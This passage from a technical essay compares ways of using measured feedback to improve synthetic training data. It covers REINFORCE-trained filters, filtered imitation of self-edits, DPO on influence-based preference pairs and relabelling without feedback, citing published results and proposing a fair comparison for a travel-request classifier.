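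When the reward is for whole datasets, keeping only the best-scoring one works badly. In the toy case with 100 examples and a noise of 1 point, the best-scoring of 72 datasets is on average only about 0.15 points better than an ordinary one, because luck in retraining largely decides which dataset scores highest. The same 72 scores are enough to estimate the gradient, and moving the logit from 0 to 1 in that direction raises the share of useful examples from 50% to 73% and accuracy by 1.2 points. But the scores can also be used to train a filter. If it learns to recognise useful examples and discards the others, accuracy rises by 2.5 points, and the generator only has to write twice as many sentences. Most of the benefit in this case comes from learning which examples are useful, which doesn't require changing the generator.

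Filtering fails if the generator almost never produces what is needed. In the experiment of Thrush and colleagues, rewards for partial matches led the generator to the target identifier, a string of 32 hexadecimal digits. Sampling and filtering could not have found it, because there are about $10^{38}$ such strings.

### A filter trained on measured improvement

Yue, Yao and Sun (2022), in *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering*, used REINFORCE to train a filter and left the generator fixed. Their task model was a BERT model that answers a question by marking a span of text in a passage. It was trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia, and they wanted it to work on other collections, such as news stories. For each new collection, they fine-tuned a question generator on 1,000 labelled questions and used it to generate another 62,000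 to 104,000 questions.

The filter, another BERT model, gives each synthetic question a value $v_l$, which serves as its probability of selection. In each of 2,000 rounds, the algorithm draws 80 synthetic questions and selects each with its probability. It then fine-tunes the task model for 20 steps, drawing four of the 80 questions at each step and learning only from the selected ones. The reward $r$ is the gain in exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, on the 1,000 labelled questions. The filter's weights $\gamma$ move along

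$$r\,\nabla_\gamma\sum_{l=1}^{80}\log\big[v_l^{\,s_l}(1-v_l)^{1-s_l}\big],$$

where $s_l$ is 1 for a selected question and 0 otherwise. Finally, the algorithm resets the task model to its original weights.

This is the same estimator as for a generator, with one reward shared by all the decisions in a round. But the filter makes only 80 yes-or-no decisions per round, while a generator chooses thousands of tokens. Because of the reset, each gain is also the new score minus the same constant, which acts as a fixed baseline.

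The 2,000 training runs process at most 160,000 examples in total, not much more than the final training on the largest collection does. Measuring the rewards requires two million predictions and probably takes more compute than the training runs.

After training, Yue and colleagues kept the 60% of synthetic questions with the highest values. The table gives F1, the word overlap with the reference answer, for task models trained on different data:

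| Training data | NewsQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 56.2 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 59.3 |
| SQuAD and 1,000 real questions | 59.8 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 62.0 |
| The same and all synthetic questions | 60.7 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| Only those a trained model answers correctly | 60.8 | 71.2 | 70.5 | 64.4 |
| Only those most probable under the generator | 61.2 | 72.1 | 70.5 | 61.7 |
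| Only those the REINFORCE filter selects | 61.6 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
| The full real training set | 64.6 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 70.3 |

The learned filter did best on all four collections, but on three of them it beat using all the synthetic questions by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. The table doesn't show how much the results varied over repeated runs. People also judged 200 of the questions. The learned filter had kept 59% of those they found sound and non-trivial, compared with 48% for the filter based on correct answers. That filter keeps only questions the model already answers correctly, so it discards the hard ones, from which the model could learn more.

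One weakness is that the same 1,000 labelled questions trained the generator and the final task model, set the reward, and could also determine which version of the filter to keep. The final measurement used separate questions.

### A filter trained on a language model's judgement

*Select High-quality Synthetic QA Pairs to Augment Training Data in MRC* (Jin and Wang, 2024) keeps the REINFORCE filter but computes the reward without training runs. Jin and Wang show Llama 2, a general language model, a passage with a generated question and answer, and ask whether the response is appropriate. The reward is the log-probability that Llama 2 assigns to "Yes", averaged over the selected questions. This average is highest if the filter selects only the single best question, but Jin and Wang use the trained filter only to rank questions, and keep the top 60%.

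Their experiments averaged three seeds and gave nearly every filter the same number of questions, which makes them a useful check on the earlier work:

| Synthetic questions used | Natural Questions, exact match | TriviaQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59.75 | 61.89 |
| Random 60% | 58.57 | 59.97 |
| Filter rewarded for measured improvement | 58.82 | 60.73 |
| Llama 2 13B as a direct filter | 58.84 | 61.07 |
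| Filter rewarded by Llama 2 13B | 59.24 | 61.82 |

In this replication, the filter rewarded for measured improvement beat random selection by only 0.3 and 0.8 points, and training on all the questions beat every filter. Yue and colleagues had found that, on TriviaQA, their filter beat training on all the questions by 4 points. On FairytaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories, the replicated filter did worse than random selection (51.6 against 52.6 in text overlap with the reference answers). Jin and Wang left out two of the filter's input features on this dataset.

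Their own filter worked slightly better than using Llama 2's scores directly, even though it was trained only on those scores. Llama 2's scores for individual questions may be erratic, and a smaller model trained on many of them could average out some of the errors.

### Imitating the self-edits that worked

Zweiger and colleagues train the generator with ReST$^{EM}$, a simpler method than PPO or GRPO. They chose it after trying the other two and finding training unstable. In their system, SEAL, a language model writes self-edits, which are training data or settings for its own fine-tuning. The model samples several self-edits for each task, and the algorithm fine-tunes a separate copy of the model with each one. It then trains the original model to imitate the self-edits that worked.

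Filtered imitation is closely related to REINFORCE. With a reward $r_{ij}$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy gradient over $N$ tasks and $M$ self-edits per task is

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{ij}),$$

where $x_{ij}$ is a self-edit. Failures drop out, and what remains is ordinary language-model training on the successes. There is no baseline, but this matters less here than with a raw accuracy of 80%. If only a fifth of the attempts succeed, most rewards are already zero.

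One experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule and the model must apply it to a new grid. Each self-edit chose among ready-made transformations of the example grids, such as rotation, and set the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and which tokens to learn from. The generator, a Llama model with one billion parameters, wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles, so the single round required 165 fine-tuning runs. On eight other puzzles with five self-edits each, 72.5% of attempts then succeeded, compared with 20% for self-edits from the model before this round and 0% without any fine-tuning.

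These 40 attempts cover only eight puzzles, which the researchers chose because a configuration designed by people was known to solve all of them. The natural baseline is therefore to find the configuration that solved the most training puzzles and apply it unchanged to these eight. This would use the same 165 fine-tuning runs without updating the generator. The paper doesn't report this baseline, so the jump from 20% to 72.5% shows that the feedback was useful, but not that the generator had to learn from it.

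The other experiment comes closer to writing training data. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters wrote a list of implications of a Wikipedia passage, and a copy trained on the passage and the list then answered questions without the passage in its prompt. Each round tested five lists for each of 50 passages, with three training runs per list. These 750 runs took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. After two rounds, accuracy on new passages was 47.0%, up from 39.7% with lists from the original model. Lists from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%.

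Changing the prompt helped more than the training did. The untrained model reached 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage in several ways and 49.3% when asked for a long list of implications. Two rounds of training then raised these scores to 55.6% and 51.8%. Training can therefore add to the gain from a better prompt, but developers who train from a poor prompt may use 1,500 runs and gain less than they would have from rewording it.

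This experiment also illustrates an advantage of updating the generator, which can then write a better list for a new passage straight away. Filtering would require questions and answers about the passage, and a training run for every candidate list. The travel company needs only one good dataset, so it would gain little from this advantage.

### More rounds with a different model

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the passage experiment with Qwen3-8B, a newer model that had already undergone reinforcement learning. Over four rounds of filtered imitation, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 40.7% with the rewriting prompt and rose from 20.3% to 27.4% with the implications prompt. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±3 points, so both changes are larger than the measured noise.

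They also let the model write its own instructions for producing the training data. When the prompt listed the best and worst earlier instructions, accuracy peaked at 45.1% after two rounds and then fell to 36.5%. The five instructions in each round became nearly identical, with their text similarity rising from 0.81 to 0.98.

Several differences from the original experiment could explain the decline in rewriting. Cheong and colleagues trained on the generated text without the passage itself, imitated the two best self-edits per passage instead of one, and used settings tuned for the older model. They also noticed that the rewrites became shorter. They hypothesize that short rewrites are often selected because they contain fewer mistakes, but that they omit facts needed to answer later questions.

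The four rounds took 3,000 fine-tuning runs. To choose the better prompt, 100 runs would probably have been enough, one per passage and prompt, because the untrained model scored 49.6% on the training passages with the rewriting prompt and 20.0% with the implications prompt. The untrained model with the rewriting prompt scored 50.3% on new passages, and no trained version in the study reached that score.

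### Preference pairs from measured influence

Montessori-Instruct, which did worse than *Optimsyn* in a comparison of influence rewards, comes nearest to testing whether a generator update is better than reusing the same scores. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model write 10,000 instructions with responses. For each pair, they trained the task model for one step on that pair alone and measured how much its loss on reference data fell. They then formed 6,792 comparisons between a helpful instruction $x^+$ and a harmful one $x^-$ from the same prompt, and trained the generator with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

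$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^+)}{\rho(x^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^-)}{\rho(x^-)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the generator and its reference model. The loss falls as the generator makes the helpful instruction more probable and the harmful one less probable, relative to the reference model. DPO can make many updates with one set of scores, whereas the full loop needs new scores after each update.

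A GPT-4 judge compared the final task models' answers with those of a model trained on the original generator's data. After a correction for answer length, the model trained on the updated generator's data won 54.9% of comparisons. In the version without an update, the most influential half of the examples served as demonstrations in the prompt for further generation, and the resulting model won 50.6%. The win rate was therefore 4.3 points higher with the update.

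However, the version without an update is a weak baseline. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 62.4% with the original generator's data to 60.7%. It also doesn't test filtering, because the task model trained on new text imitating the influential examples rather than on the examples themselves. A direct test of filtering would be to generate 20,000 examples and train on the best 10,000. The choice of signal accounts for a smaller part of the gain. When GPT-4o's ratings replaced influence and the generator was still updated, the result was 53.4%.

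Data written by GPT-4o gave 55.0%, the same as one round of updating the smaller generator. A second round raised the smaller generator's result to 56.8%. A generator trained for a task model with 1.1 billion parameters also produced better data for four larger models, so developers can sometimes get the feedback from a small task model.

### Generation without feedback

Many developers don't measure improvement. In *Generate, Annotate, and Learn*, He, Nassar and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on a task's real sentences without their labels and used it to generate 40 times as many new ones. They then used a strong classifier to label the new sentences with probabilities for each class, and trained a smaller classifier on the result. The smaller classifier's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 81.2 to 84.3. Using the strong classifier's labels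 on the real sentences alone gave 81.5, and translating the real sentences into German and back gave 82.9.

Labelling after generation turned out to be essential. When the generator received the class in its prompt and the classifier trusted that class as the label, results were worse than with no synthetic data:

| Synthetic data | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 78.8 | 90.1 | 63.6 |
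| Written for a class, which serves as the label | 92.9 | 74.4 | 86.0 | 58.4 |
| Written for a class, relabelled by a classifier | 95.4 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 65.2 |

The travel loop takes its labels from the prompt, so reinforcement learning may help there partly by reducing the number of mislabelled sentences. Relabelling gives the same benefit without retraining the generator on a reward, but it requires a classifier whose labels are more accurate than the prompt's. A classifier trained on 30 seed sentences might not be accurate enough, but a large language model could label the sentences instead.

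The same large model could also write them. In the experiments above, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nearly matched or beat smaller generators after one or two rounds of feedback, and much stronger models have appeared since. But a stronger model does not always write more useful data. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Li and colleagues' task model scored 5.9 out of 10 after training on data from GPT-4o and 6.5 after training on data from the original Llama generator.

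### A fair comparison

A fair test would give every method the same number of task-model trainings, the same real examples, several random seeds and a test set that influenced no decision. With a budget of 800 retrainings, the travel company could compare these uses:

| Method | Use of the 800 retrainings |
|---|---|
| Choosing a prompt | Score 20 prompts with 40 datasets each and keep the best |
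| Learned filter | Train a selector on 800 scored subsets of a fixed pool |
| Filtered imitation | Fine-tune the generator on the best datasets, in several rounds |
| Full loop | Make 200 policy-gradient updates with four datasets each |

A fifth method should be to prompt a strong model once and relabel its output, although this needs no retraining for feedback. All the final classifiers should train on the same 340 real sentences and the same number of generated ones. Using the whole pool beat every filter on two datasets in Jin and Wang's experiments, so a version that trains on all of it is worth adding.

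The developers also have to repeat each search from the beginning, because retraining only the final classifier would not show how much the results vary between runs of reinforcement learning. Five repetitions of the four methods require 16,000 retrainings, or about 133 hours at 30 seconds each. Repeating the searches does not reduce the error from the small test set, so differences below about 5 points would remain uncertain.

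The published experiments differ widely in how much feedback they used and what they compared it with:

| System | Does feedback change the generator? | Task-model trainings for feedback | Closest alternative without a generator update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | No | 2,000 short runs | All synthetic questions |
| Jin and Wang | No | None | Llama 2's scores used directly |
| Zweiger and colleagues, puzzles | Yes | 165 | Untrained generator |
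| Zweiger and colleagues, passages | Yes | 1,500 | Untrained generator with several prompts |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | 10,000 single steps | Influential examples in the prompt |
| He and colleagues | No | None | Labels for real sentences only |
| Generative Conversational Networks | Yes | 15 | Generator trained on seed data only |

None of these comparisons meets all four conditions. Jin and Wang averaged several seeds and equalised the amount of selected data, but kept the generator fixed, so their results concern only filters. Li and colleagues used the same kind of influence scores with and without an update, but reported no repeated runs. Generative Conversational Networks measures its gains by comparing 15 rounds of feedback with none. Thrush and colleagues showed that other rewards failed to teach the generator a new language, but did not compare updating with filtering.

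### When updating the generator pays

Collecting more real labels is usually the better first step. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, 1,000 real questions raised F1 by an average of 6.1 points across four collections. Adding all the synthetic questions raised it by another 2.0 points, and the learned filter added 2.0 more, though the replication casts doubt on the last figure. If a person can label four travel requests a minute, 200 more labels take 50 minutes. A company with 50 labelled sentences should therefore collect more before it trains a generator, since it also needs a larger reward set. A company with several thousand can train the classifier on them directly and will probably gain little from generated text.

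Reinforcement learning is easier to justify when the available real examples can measure progress but are hard to train on. This is true of the private documents in DP-RFT, which the developers are not allowed to read, and of the mathematics problems used by Sundaram and colleagues. The task model had failed every attempt at those problems, so practising on them directly would have given it almost no reward to learn from, while generated problems could supply easier steps.

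How much reinforcement learning adds also depends on the strength of the generator. If a tenth of its sentences are useful and a filter can recognise them, discarding the rest takes little compute. If a strong model already writes mostly useful sentences when prompted well, neither method can improve it much. Updating the generator helps most when useful sentences are too rare to collect by sampling, but related sentences earn enough reward to guide it towards them. If it doesn't produce those either, reinforcement learning has no signal to start from, and the developers need a different prompt or more seed data.

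The number of training runs worth spending on the search depends on how often the developers will use the generator. If they need only one travel classifier, a single dataset has to justify an 800-run search. If the company needs similar classifiers for 50 airlines and the trained generator works for all of them, the search averages 16 runs per classifier, while a method that scores each new dataset by retraining needs new training runs for every airline.
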